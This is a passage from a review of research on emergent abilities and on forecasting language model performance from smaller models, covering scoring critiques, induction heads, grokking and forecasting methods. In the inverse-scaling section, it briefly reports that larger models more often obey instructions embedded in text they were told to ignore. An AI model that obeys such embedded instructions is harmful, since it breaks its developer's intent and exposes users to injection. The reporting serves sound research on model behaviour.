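The critique is harder to apply to multiple-choice tests, because each answer is a single choice and doesn't depend on getting a long chain of parts right. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the jumps on these tests to the way each question's score switches from 0 to 1 when the model gives the right option a higher probability than the others. But a test averages over thousands of questions, and if they switch at different model sizes, the average should rise gradually.

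A rough calculation shows how quickly a gradual improvement should appear on two-option questions. If a model's preference for the right option varies across questions along a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the model scores 50 per cent. If the average rises to 0.1, the score rises to 54 per cent, and at 0.5 it reaches 69 per cent. Even a slight general preference for right answers would therefore be visible on a large test. If the score stays flat, the models probably have no such preference yet.

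The best evidence that some flat starts are real comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), the study that found a loss threshold for MMLU. Besides testing three models during training, the team trained 28 smaller ones from scratch on varying amounts of text. On eight of the 12 tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four, which were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and two sets of mathematics word problems, all had a threshold at a loss of about 2.2 nats.

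RACE, the reading comprehension test, was one of the eight tests that improved from the start. Like MMLU, it has multiple-choice exam questions, and the models saw worked examples of both in the prompt. If the scoring method alone caused MMLU's flat start, RACE should have had one too. Du and colleagues suggest that difficulty explains the difference, since RACE supplies the article that contains the answer while MMLU requires outside knowledge.

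They also scored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability of the correct option, a continuous measure. That probability stayed flat above the same threshold and rose below it. They did not run this check on the mathematics problems, where a model must get several steps right to reach the answer, so all-or-nothing scoring could still explain the flat start there.

Du and colleagues report that scores climbed gradually as the loss kept falling below the threshold, though Berti and colleagues describe this improvement as abrupt. Du and colleagues' result supports a bend in the curve, where a model goes from no measurable progress on a test to steady improvement. A bend is less dramatic than a jump, but it is just as much of a problem for extrapolating from the flat part.

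Du and colleagues propose defining an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. This would explain how a smooth scaling law can produce a threshold in model size, which is the size at which the loss falls below a critical value. Their critical value of 2.2 applies only to their own training text and tokens. They also warn that further thresholds may not appear in larger models.

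Their findings cast doubt on another of Schaeffer and colleagues' tests. LaMDA had shown jumps on several BIG-bench tasks under the multiple-choice score, but the jumps disappeared under the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. As with log-likelihood, a model can improve its Brier score without getting better at answering the questions. On four-option questions, a model that ignores the question and always puts all its probability on option A scores 1.5 on average, while one that ignores the question and always puts 25 per cent on each option scores 0.75.

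Du and colleagues therefore treat 0.75 as the score for guessing, and count only improvement beyond it. They apply the equivalent baselines to the four LaMDA tasks and find that only the largest model beat chance, so the smooth curve showed no skill in the smaller models. They had to guess how Schaeffer and colleagues had adjusted the scores for the number of options. If they guessed correctly, this test is mild evidence for emergence rather than evidence against it.

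Some abrupt changes also appear directly in the loss. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Gu and colleagues, who trained models on a large amount of web text mixed with made-up biographies. Below a certain model size, or a certain proportion of biographies, models memorised almost none of the biographies, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above that threshold, they learned quickly, and the change was visible in the validation loss on biographies.

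Summaries of the debate still differ. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) credits Schaeffer and colleagues with showing that jumps largely disappear under continuous metrics. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that metrics explain some cases but not all. The second view fits the evidence better, because the choice of metric explains much of the apparent suddenness in arithmetic and other tasks with long exact answers, but not the flat start on MMLU.

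### When only a complete answer is useful

Even where scoring does explain a jump, the jump may matter to the model's users. Wei replied in 2023 that exact match is often what users want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38 and has little use for 37, even though 37 is closer than −2.591. Wei agreed that a smoother score would be very valuable if it let researchers predict a larger model's exact-match score, but had seen no substantial evidence that it could. Quanta Magazine reported a similar objection from other scientists, who did not think the critique had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

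Wei also answered two complaints about the graphs. The first was that the jumps come from plotting model size on a logarithmic scale. Wei redrew a graph of arithmetic scores on a linear scale, and the rise between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still there. Labs also increase model size by multiplication, so a logarithmic scale shows the choices they face. The second complaint was that scores would look continuous if researchers trained enough models of intermediate size. Wei accepted that this might be true, since adding one parameter to a million-parameter model is unlikely to transform it. But scores for models below the threshold would still be flat, and extending a flat line would still give the wrong forecast.

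This second reply changes the claim somewhat. An ability that improves gradually over a tenfold range of model sizes may still surprise a lab whose next model is ten times larger, but it is not as sudden as many readers of the 2022 papers understood it to be.

Windows on Theory compares the problem to learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. An athlete's jumps get higher gradually, but over a short stretch of training the athlete goes from almost never clearing the hurdle to almost always clearing it. Jump height is a better guide to the athlete's progress, but in a race only clearing the hurdle counts.

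Much useful work consists of many steps that must all be right. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time finishes the task 8 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent it finishes 61 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent it finishes 95 per cent of the time. A fairly small gain in reliability at each step can therefore turn a model that rarely finishes the task into one that usually does. The effect is weaker if the model can detect and correct its mistakes.

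A researcher can anticipate a jump in arithmetic scores by counting the correct digits in each answer. As Windows on Theory points out, many real tasks don't divide so neatly, and people may not know which steps a task requires until a person or model has completed it.

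## How a smooth average can hide sudden changes inside a model

All-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look like a jump, while averaging can hide real jumps. The loss in a scaling law is a mean over all the text in a test set, and any one skill affects only a small part of that text. A model could therefore acquire many skills abruptly while its loss fell smoothly.

Suppose that one token in a million depends on being able to add four-digit numbers. If a model suddenly learns to do this, and its loss on those tokens falls from 5 nats to 0.1, its average loss falls by about five millionths of a nat. By the 2020 compute law, doubling the compute of a model with a loss of 2 nats lowers the loss by about 0.07 nats, roughly 14,000 times as much, so nobody looking at the loss curve would notice the new skill.

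This only shows that sudden changes could be hidden. Thousands of skills that all improve gradually would also produce a smooth average. To find out which is happening, researchers have to examine small parts of the loss separately or look inside the network.

### Induction heads

One sudden change is large enough to show up in the average. Attention heads are the parts of a Transformer that let it use earlier tokens when predicting the next one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied induction heads, a type of attention head that continues repeated patterns. If a passage has already mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and "Mrs" comes up again, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely. It relies on another head in an earlier layer, which attaches to each token a record of the token before it. The induction head uses these records to locate the token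 that followed the earlier "Mrs".

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much a model gains from context by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. Early in training the difference was less than 0.15 nats. Between about 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens of training it rose to roughly 0.4 and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period. The change left a small bump in the overall loss curve because repetition is so common in text. The team points out that the emergence of arithmetic, by contrast, would be microscopic on that curve.

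The change made some predictions worse. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter novel, models got better at predicting later mentions of the Dursleys but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had come right after every earlier "Mrs".

The evidence that induction heads cause the improvement is strong for small models. One-layer networks normally can't form these heads, and they gained little from context. When the team changed the design so that a single layer was enough, these networks improved too. Switching off the induction heads in small trained models removed much of the benefit of context, and nearly all of it in models built only from attention layers. For the largest models, the team had only a correlation, based on about 15 snapshots of each model during training.

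This sudden change during training would not appear as a jump on a graph comparing finished models of different sizes. Every model with more than one layer went through it early on, and models of very different sizes ended at about the same value, 0.4 nats. Worked examples helped the largest GPT-3 models much more than the smallest, and the early formation of induction heads can't fully explain that difference.

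### Grokking

Other networks change suddenly long after they seem to have finished learning. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small Transformers on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. The networks were shown some entries in a table of sums or other operations and had to predict the rest.

In one experiment, researchers trained a network on half the table for division on a 97-hour clock. Within 1,000 training steps, it got almost all of those entries right. But it showed very little ability to fill in the other half until about step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to master it. The researchers called this delayed success grokking. It was typical when the network had barely enough examples to learn the rule. With more examples, performance on the training entries and the remaining entries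 improved closer together in time.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how one such network added numbers on a 113-hour clock. The network represents each number as a position on a circle and adds two numbers by combining their rotations. It does this at five frequencies, each going round the circle a different number of times, and the right answer is the one that fits all five. When the researchers removed everything except these frequencies from the network's output, its loss fell by 70 per cent. Removing any one of the five greatly increased the loss.

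They could then go back through training and measure how well the network did with only those five frequencies, and how much it depended on them. Training had three stages, measured in epochs, or passes through the training data:

- In the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised its examples.
- Until about epoch 9,400, it gradually built the circular method, while its loss on new sums stayed high.
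- Until about epoch 14,000, it shed the memorised answers, and its loss on new sums suddenly fell.

The network dropped the memorised answers because of weight decay, a setting that pushes parameters towards zero during training, and the circular method works with smaller parameters than a memorised list does. The sudden success came after the network had built most of the circular method. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) found the same three stages in networks that learned other mathematical operations.

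This explains the jump well, but only in hindsight, because the researchers had to understand the finished network before they knew which frequencies to track. Nanda and colleagues say they could not predict when the sudden fall would come. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers still usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training.

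Grokking also depends heavily on how researchers train the network. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. The networks that grokked saw the same few thousand examples repeatedly, while the large language models of 2022 saw most of their text only once or a few times. There is little reason to think the jumps in GPT-3's or PaLM's scores came from grokking in this strict sense.

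### Parity

A long delay can occur without repeated examples. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) gave networks new examples at every step. In one version of the task, the network reads a random string of 50 ones and zeros and must say whether the number of ones in three particular positions is odd or even. It isn't told which positions matter, and there are 19,600 possible sets of three.

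A network that has identified only two of the three positions still gets half its answers wrong, because the third digit is equally likely to be a one or a zero. The network's error stays near 50 per cent for most of training and then drops quickly to zero.

The network progresses gradually towards the right combination while its error stays flat, rather than trying combinations at random. Its parameters moved steadily away from their starting values during this period, because each batch of examples pushed slightly harder on the positions that mattered. A random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but none of the team's million training runs did. The time a network needed also depended mostly on its random starting parameters and much less on which examples it saw. For a simplified network and long strings, Barak and colleagues proved that almost all the training time passes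 before the error falls even to 49 per cent.

A smoother score would not have revealed the networks' gradual progress on parity, because loss is already a continuous measure and their loss on this task also stayed flat. Continuous scores therefore don't always give early warning. In both parity and grokking, performance changed suddenly even though the parameters changed gradually. Induction heads are better evidence of rapid internal change, though even they took billions of tokens to form.

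### How steps add up to a power law

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) developed in detail the idea that a power law in the loss comes from adding up the effects of learning many separate skills, which they call quanta. They assume that a model either has each skill or lacks it, and that the skills' frequencies of use in text follow a power law.

The table shows how small the steps become, assuming that the k-th most common skill applies to a share of tokens proportional to 1/k² and that lacking the skill adds 2 nats to the loss on each of those tokens.

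| Skills learned | Remaining reducible loss (nats) | Reduction from the latest skill (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.012 | 0.00012 |
| 1,000 | 0.0012 | 0.0000012 |

The tenth skill removes about a tenth of the remaining loss, the hundredth about a hundredth, and the thousandth about a thousandth. The model gains each skill all at once, but after the first few dozen, the drops in loss are too small to see. More generally, if the shares are proportional to 1/k^(1+α), the loss remaining after n skills is roughly proportional to n^−α. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size, which gives a scaling law for parameters.

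Michaud and colleagues built a task that meets these assumptions. It combined 500 parity problems, some much more common than others, with each example labeled by problem. Networks learned individual problems abruptly, roughly from most to least common, while the average loss followed a power law in model size, data and training time.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, measured how much averaging smooths the loss curve. With 64 parity problems, the average loss took 22.6 times as long to fall as the loss on a typical single problem. They also let skills depend on one another. When a problem required two skills, its loss dropped to a halfway level after the network learned one, stayed there, and dropped again after it learned the other.

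### Does language work this way?

These experiments show that steps can add up to a power law, but it's much less clear that they do so in language models. Michaud and colleagues measured the losses of the Pythia models, an open family with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters (not counting embeddings), on about 10 million tokens. The loss dropped at one model size on some tokens, but on most it improved at several sizes.

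The researchers interpret a gradual improvement as the combined effect of several skills on the same token. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because enough small steps can approximate any smooth curve. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation.

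They also tried to measure how common different skills are. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and grouped those whose losses responded to similar changes in the parameters. Many of the groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. On logarithmic axes, group size fell with rank at a slope of about −1.24. The theory predicted −1.08, and they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

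This agreement only weakly supports the theory. The prediction comes from a loss curve fitted without a floor, although the theory's equation has one. With a model-size exponent of 0.35, as in the corrected Chinchilla equation, the predicted slope would be −1.35, which fits the measurement about equally well.

The exponents are a stricter test. Michaud and colleagues assume that a model needs a certain number of examples to learn each skill. If so, the exponent for data should be α/(1+α), which is smaller than α, the exponent for model size. In the corrected Chinchilla equation, α is 0.35, which gives an expected data exponent of 0.26, but the actual one is 0.37. The 2020 exponents don't fit either, since an α of 0.076 gives 0.071 for data and Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.095.

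These mismatches count against the assumption about how quickly models learn skills, but not necessarily against the idea that skills are discrete. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a "domino" model, in which models learn discrete skills one after another, so the number learned grows in proportion to training time. It predicts equal exponents for model size and training time, which is closer to the published results, though the paper does not claim to fully describe scaling. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still uses the original model, deriving from it an equation for language models that have to reuse a limited supply of text.

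### Looking for steps during training

A more direct approach is to look for hidden steps while a language model is learning. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) split the loss by token. Because one token may depend on several skills, they also split it by the direction in which training moved the parameters, hoping that each skill corresponds to its own direction.

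They first trained a network with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits by place value but did not isolate those that involved carrying a one, which made up at most 51 per cent of any group. Grouping them by direction produced a group in which 97 per cent involved a carry. In a model with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, the same method found groups for particular grammatical constructions. The model improved suddenly on some of these while the ordinary loss curve stayed smooth.

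In the arithmetic network, 36 per cent of the groups had a breakthrough after the overall loss had levelled off, whereas grouping by ordinary loss found none. But the researchers date a breakthrough to the moment when improvement speeds up most, and every curve has such a moment, even a gentle one. The figure is therefore better evidence that the network kept learning after the overall loss levelled off than that it learned suddenly. The method would also be expensive to apply to large models, because it needs frequent snapshots of the whole network.

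### Whether chance decides which models acquire a skill

If skills are all-or-nothing, two models trained in the same way might differ in which ones they acquire. Michaud and colleagues suggested training several models of each size with different random seeds and checking whether the average loss on a token falls smoothly. But if 20, 50 and then 80 per cent of models have a skill as size increases, the average improves steadily even though each model either has the skill or lacks it. Researchers therefore also need to see how the individual results are distributed.

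Zhao and colleagues did this with the hundreds of small networks that split into mostly failing and mostly succeeding groups. In the addition task, networks trained on sums of up to 35 digits had to add 40-digit numbers. No single-layer network could do it, however wide. Successful networks appeared quite abruptly at three layers, but most networks of that size still failed. So the smallest network able to learn a skill can be much smaller than one that typically learns it.

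They found a similar split in networks trained to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fitted both the correct rule and a simpler rule based on word order, and the test sentences showed which one a network had learned. Networks with three layers typically scored about 70 per cent, while most of those with six scored 100 per cent and some scored zero. The larger networks applied a single rule more consistently, but which rule they learned still depended partly on chance.

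Their test on real language models is less convincing than it sounds. They took Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU made up 10 per cent of the text, copies of the 500-million-parameter model split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other 25 per cent or more. Copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model all scored around 25 per cent or better.

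However, guessing would score 25 per cent, and a score near zero means the model failed to answer in the multiple-choice format. The copies therefore differed mainly in whether they could use the format, not in their knowledge of the 57 subjects. The experiment also repeated only the last part of training. Still, the split appeared in the loss on MMLU as well as in accuracy, while the loss on the training text varied smoothly across the 80 copies, with no sign of two groups. A developer who checked only the loss on the training text could have missed the split.

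Not every skill depends on chance. Induction heads formed in all the models with more than one layer that Olsson and colleagues examined. Chance may matter most for skills that few training examples require, or for which an easier but wrong rule fits the data. Repeating a frontier training run hundreds of times is too expensive, so it's hard to say how many of a large model's abilities depend on chance.

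### From one training run to larger models

Most of this evidence comes from tracking one network during training, whereas the emergent abilities reported in 2022 were differences between finished models of different sizes. The two are related, because in the task with 500 parity problems, individual problems became learnable above a certain model size as well as after a certain amount of training, though the results for size were noisier. Xia and colleagues found that models with the same general loss perform similarly whatever their size, which also suggests that some findings about training apply to differences in size.

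But size and training time are not interchangeable. Barak and colleagues found that making a network wider sped up learning only up to a point. A sudden change during training may happen in models of every size, as with induction heads, or only in those large enough to learn the skill. Only the second kind would show up as a jump between finished models of different sizes.

The toy tasks are also much narrower than the abilities people worry about. Adding on a clock face uses one method, while writing a working program requires knowing a language, understanding the request and being able to check for mistakes. In Michaud and colleagues' account, a test score rises gradually if it depends on skills that a model learns at very different stages, and sharply if it depends on one skill or on several learned at about the same time. Progress would therefore tend to be smooth on broad tests, where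 partial knowledge earns partial credit.

Results on a broad task can still improve suddenly if the task needs several skills at once. A model that can write code and understand a request may fail at nearly every long programming job until it also learns to find its own errors. Whether deception would appear suddenly is also uncertain, because it might depend on one skill that develops late or on many that develop gradually.

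## Whether an ability can be forecast from smaller models

Researchers can test whether an ability is predictable without settling whether it develops gradually inside the model. They hide a large model's score, forecast it from smaller models, and compare the forecast with the actual score. The 2022 surveys of sudden abilities did not do this. They graphed the large models' known scores alongside those of smaller models, without forecasting them first.

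A trial is stricter if the lab records its forecast before the large model exists, because the lab can't then adjust its method to fit the result. More often, researchers take public models, set the stronger ones aside, and forecast their scores from those of the weaker ones. This is much cheaper, but researchers who can see the stronger models' scores may settle on whichever method happens to work. The gap in compute also matters, because a forecast for a model with twice the compute is fairly easy and not very useful to a developer deciding whether to pay for a hundredfold increase.

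### From compute to loss to score

The usual method has two steps. The forecaster fits a scaling law to small models and reads off the loss that a larger model should reach. Then the forecaster fits a curve relating the small models' losses to their scores on a task, and reads off the score at the predicted loss. The curve is often S-shaped:

score = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here L is the loss, b is the score from guessing, and b + a is the highest score the curve can reach. L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between b and b + a, and k sets how steeply the curve rises.

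Suppose scores on a four-option test start at 25 per cent and level off at 90, with L₀ = 2.0 nats and k = 10. A model with a loss of 2.0 scores 57.5 per cent, but a forecaster who expected a loss of 2.05 would have predicted 49.5 per cent. An error of 2.5 per cent in the loss produces an error of 8 points in the score.

Small errors in the loss are easy to make. Lourie and colleagues studied small models and traced many bad loss forecasts to careless tuning. When they tried random training settings at several model sizes, only 8 per cent of the settings came close to the best loss for a model with 4 million parameters, compared with 28 per cent for one with 134 million.

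Errors in the second step can be much larger. In the example, a small model with a loss of 2.4 scores 26 per cent. If L₀ were 1.8 instead of 2.0, it would score 25 per cent, and ordinary noise would hide the difference. But at a loss of 2.0, the predicted score is 57.5 per cent if L₀ is 2.0 and 33 per cent if it is 1.8. A forecaster whose models all score near chance cannot tell which curve is right.

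The method also assumes that models with the same loss on general text will do equally well on the task, which may not hold if their training data differs.

### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts that OpenAI recorded before it finished training GPT-4. One was for the model's final loss on OpenAI's own computer code, which was not in the training data. Researchers fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They made the forecast shortly after the run began, without looking at partial results, and the final loss was close to the fitted curve.

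The other forecast was for HumanEval, a test in which a model writes short Python functions. OpenAI measured the pass rate on each problem, which is the share of the model's attempts that work, and found that

average of −ln(pass rate) = α / C^k

where C is compute and α and k are positive constants. The logarithm makes progress visible in models that nearly always fail, because going from one success in 1,000 attempts to one in 100 counts for as much as going from one in ten to certain success. OpenAI fitted this law to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

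The researchers set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. They published the graph for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. Forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest problems.

This was a strict trial over a long range, and the result is impressive. But the forecast covered only problems that every model in the comparison could solve at least once in a large number of attempts. An emergent ability in the 2022 sense would more likely lie among the problems OpenAI left out. The average logarithm of the pass rate also doesn't determine the mean pass rate. A model that solves each of two problems half the time has the same average logarithm as one that always solves the first and solves the second a quarter of the time, but their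 mean pass rates are 50 and 62.5 per cent. OpenAI's forecast did not cover the full test, on which GPT-4 solved 67 per cent of the problems.

Outsiders can't check the result closely either. OpenAI gave no numerical error for either forecast, and it kept GPT-4's size and compute secret. It also wrote that some capabilities remained hard to predict, and gave an example in which extrapolating from smaller models would have predicted the wrong direction of change.

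### When larger models do worse

The example came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest held in 2022 and 2023 for tasks on which larger models do worse. In McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, the organisers describe 99 entries, which they tested on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind trained with between 10¹⁸ and 10²³ operations. They gave prizes to 11 entries and suggested four causes:

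- Larger models rely more on text they have memorised. When asked to finish "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy", they were more likely to write "fonder".
- They imitate human mistakes. Told that John has a dog if he has any pet, and that he has no dog, larger models more often rejected the valid conclusion that he has no pet.
- They do an easier task in place of the real one. Asked what a beagle is not, they chose "dog" over "pigeon".
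- They pick up a misleading pattern from correct examples in the prompt.

OpenAI's example, Hindsight Neglect, belongs to the last group. The model reads about a bet and must say whether taking it was the right decision. In one question, David has a 94 per cent chance of losing $50 and a 6 per cent chance of winning $5. The bet loses $46.70 on average, so the right answer is no, even though he happens to win. In all ten worked examples before the question, good bets had paid off and bad bets had lost money, so a model could answer every example correctly by looking only at the result.

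On questions about whether a bet was worth taking, small models scored about as well as guessing. At about 10²² training operations, models began to judge bets by their results and scored below chance. Accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then rose to 100 per cent with GPT-4. Anyone who had extended the downward trend would have expected GPT-4 to fail almost every question.

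The reversal makes sense if a task has an easy wrong method and a harder right one. Small models can use neither, medium-sized models use the wrong one, and large models use the right one, so accuracy falls and then rises with size. Scores well below chance are then a useful warning, because a model that is reliably wrong on two-option questions must be responding to something in them, but a forecaster can't tell from these scores when accuracy will start to rise.

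Google researchers found that the largest PaLM improved on seven of the 11 winning tasks. McKenzie and colleagues point out that on three of those seven it still did worse than the smallest PaLM. GPT-4 also remained poor at changing the endings of famous phrases. (GPT-4 may differ from earlier models in more than scale, so its results are weaker evidence about scaling than PaLM's.)

Performance can also improve with scale and then decline. In one winning task, the developer tells a model to repeat or capitalise sentences and to ignore any instructions inside them. One of the sentences is itself an instruction to do something else. Models improved at this up to about 10²¹ operations, as they learned to copy the pattern. Larger models did worse, apparently because they were better at following instructions, including those they were supposed to ignore. A developer who had tested only the small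 models would have expected the problem to go away.

The contest can't show how common such reversals are, because people designed the entries to produce them. The organisers awarded none of the larger prizes, partly because no entry showed serious enough real-world consequences. Adding more worked examples to the prompt improved the trend on most tasks.

### How many tasks follow a predictable curve

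*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) took results on 46 tasks from an earlier study of models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and checked whether scores on each task followed a simple curve as the loss fell. They did on only 18 tasks, or 39 per cent. On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend, or were too noisy to use.

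A task could also move between categories when the experiment changed. Lourie and colleagues compared the results with those of a second study that had used ten of the same tasks. Performance on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, changed direction in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second, where the questions had more answer options. BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, had a visible trend only in the first study, which covered a wider range of losses. The models' losses in the second study were too close together for a trend to be visible.

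Even the text used to measure loss affected the results. On CoQA, a test of questions asked in conversation, models trained on the web dataset RedPajama seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4, another web dataset, when loss was measured on C4. The order reversed when the researchers measured loss on computer code.

So 39 per cent is better read as a result about one group of fairly small models than as the share of abilities that are predictable. Some tasks that looked flat or noisy would probably have followed a curve if the study had included larger models, but that does little to help a forecaster who has only the smaller ones. Lourie and colleagues recommend checking for a predictable trend in each new setting before relying on it.

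### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

Many of these tasks are multiple choice. In a 2024 paper, Schaeffer and colleagues identified where predictability is lost in calculating scores on such tasks. Using 12 tests and five families of models, they measured how closely the result at each stage of the calculation tracked training compute for each question.

On the ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-likelihood of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of the questions. Comparing the right answer's probability with those of the other options reduced that share to 40 per cent, and then converting the result into right or wrong reduced it further. Using the Brier score instead of accuracy did not restore the correlation lost in the comparison.

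The wrong options make accuracy on multiple-choice questions hard to forecast. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.4. If the three wrong options get 0.2 each, the model answers correctly, but if one of them gets 0.6, it answers wrongly. For any given probability of the right option, the probability of a wrong one could vary by several orders of magnitude.

These variations do not cancel out over a large test either. Moving probability from one wrong option to another can make a right answer wrong, and nothing guarantees an equal change in the opposite direction on another question. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend for every option of every question, but leave open whether anyone could extrapolate such trends accurately.

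### Forecasting one test from others

A forecaster can also use scores on other tests instead of loss. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto collected the scores of 77 public models on eight standard tests. Three summary measures accounted for about 97 per cent of the variation between models, and a single measure of general ability accounted for nearly 80 per cent. Within a model family, general ability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. Families differed mainly in how much ability they got from the same compute.

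The researchers then used an S-shaped curve to relate these measures to scores on harder tasks. They fitted the curve to 47 weaker models, trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, and used it to forecast the scores of 30 stronger ones. Their main examples were four BIG-bench tasks from the 2022 list of emergent abilities: subtraction, multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. With so many models plotted, the apparent jumps became steep but smooth curves. The forecasts were roughly right about where scores would rise, and were much more accurate than forecasts based on compute alone.

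For the two arithmetic tasks, Ruan and colleagues lowered the compute limit to a quarter of its usual level because, by 2024, too many of the weaker models could already do the sums almost perfectly. Keeping the usual limit would have made the forecast trivial.

In a stricter test, they published their fitted equations in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 newly released models. These included a version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, nearly 60 times as many as the Llama 2 model that had set the limit. The forecasts for the four tasks remained accurate. In a separate trial, they used weaker models to forecast how well GPT-4 would carry out tasks over many steps as an agent, and the forecast was again close. Programming scores were especially useful for this. The method also forecast how much chain-of-thought prompting, a technique that the 2022 survey had called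 emergent, would help stronger models.

This is the best evidence that some of the original emergent abilities were predictable. But the forecast requires that a few of the weaker models score at least slightly above chance. The forecaster must also know the target model's scores on the standard tests, which usually means the model already exists. A lab planning a new model would first have to forecast those scores from compute within its own family of models, which adds another source of error.

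### Making the task easier for small models

If small models score at chance on a task, researchers can help them until they do better and then estimate how they would do without the help. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, did this by fine-tuning models on examples of the task. Using partly trained copies of an open 3-billion-parameter model, they found that fine-tuned models began to beat chance at a higher loss than models given only a prompt. The more examples a model was fine-tuned on, the earlier its score began to rise.

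They described the pattern with an equation:

E = k(ln D)^α + c

E is the loss at which scores start to rise, D is the number of training examples, and the other terms are constants fitted to the data. Reducing D to the few examples in an ordinary prompt forecasts when scores will rise without fine-tuning.

The team tried this on four tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. (MMLU scores stayed flat at first even on a continuous measure, as Du and colleagues had also found.) Each forecast fell within 0.1 nats of the point where the ability actually appeared. Some forecasts relied on models trained with only a quarter of the compute at which the ability appeared.

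Under the 2020 compute law, reducing a loss of 2.0 nats by 0.1 takes nearly three times the compute, so a forecast that is off by 0.1 nats is off by most of the fourfold increase in compute it is meant to cover. Many of the forecasts were closer than that, but Snell and colleagues' uncertainty estimates left some chance that the ability would appear much later. The equation forecasts where the score begins to rise, but gives little information about how high it will go.

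In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave models part of a worked solution to each problem. They could show only the beginning, hide some of the words, or let a stronger model that had seen the solution influence each token. Scores rose smoothly as the hints got longer, even for models that scored almost nothing without them.

Raising the hint level had much the same effect as adding compute, so the team fitted a single S-shaped curve as a function of β₁ × log(compute) + β₂ × hint level, where the two constants set how much compute a hint is equivalent to. They then set the hint level to zero to forecast results on the original test.

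The longest-range forecast used models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to predict the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10²³. The larger model scored 25.9 per cent, and the forecast was within 3 points. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10²² operations reduced that error by only one point. Hints reduced the typical error from 21 points to 4.3 across five families of models and three sets of questions. In one case, the ordinary method predicted nearly 100 per cent for a model that scored 12 per cent.

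These are large improvements, but the researchers made the forecasts after the target models existed. Their main results also exclude any case in which every model scored zero or every model scored above zero. The GSM8K forecasts depended heavily on training several copies of each small model and averaging their scores. With one copy at most sizes, the average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. The method also needs a correct worked solution to every problem, so it can't forecast an ability that nobody has written a test for yet.

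### Forecasting in 2026

Over shorter ranges, some scores are now very predictable. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on the histories of 144 training runs. The network forecasts the later scores in a new run from the scores in the first fifth and the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens. Its average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 points for S-shaped curves fitted to each task, even though the researchers gave the curves the true future loss.

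The tasks varied a good deal. The table gives average errors in percentage points for some of them, along with the error from always guessing the average score in the training data.

| Test | Guessing the average | S-curve given the true loss | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 6.6 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.6 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| MMLU | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
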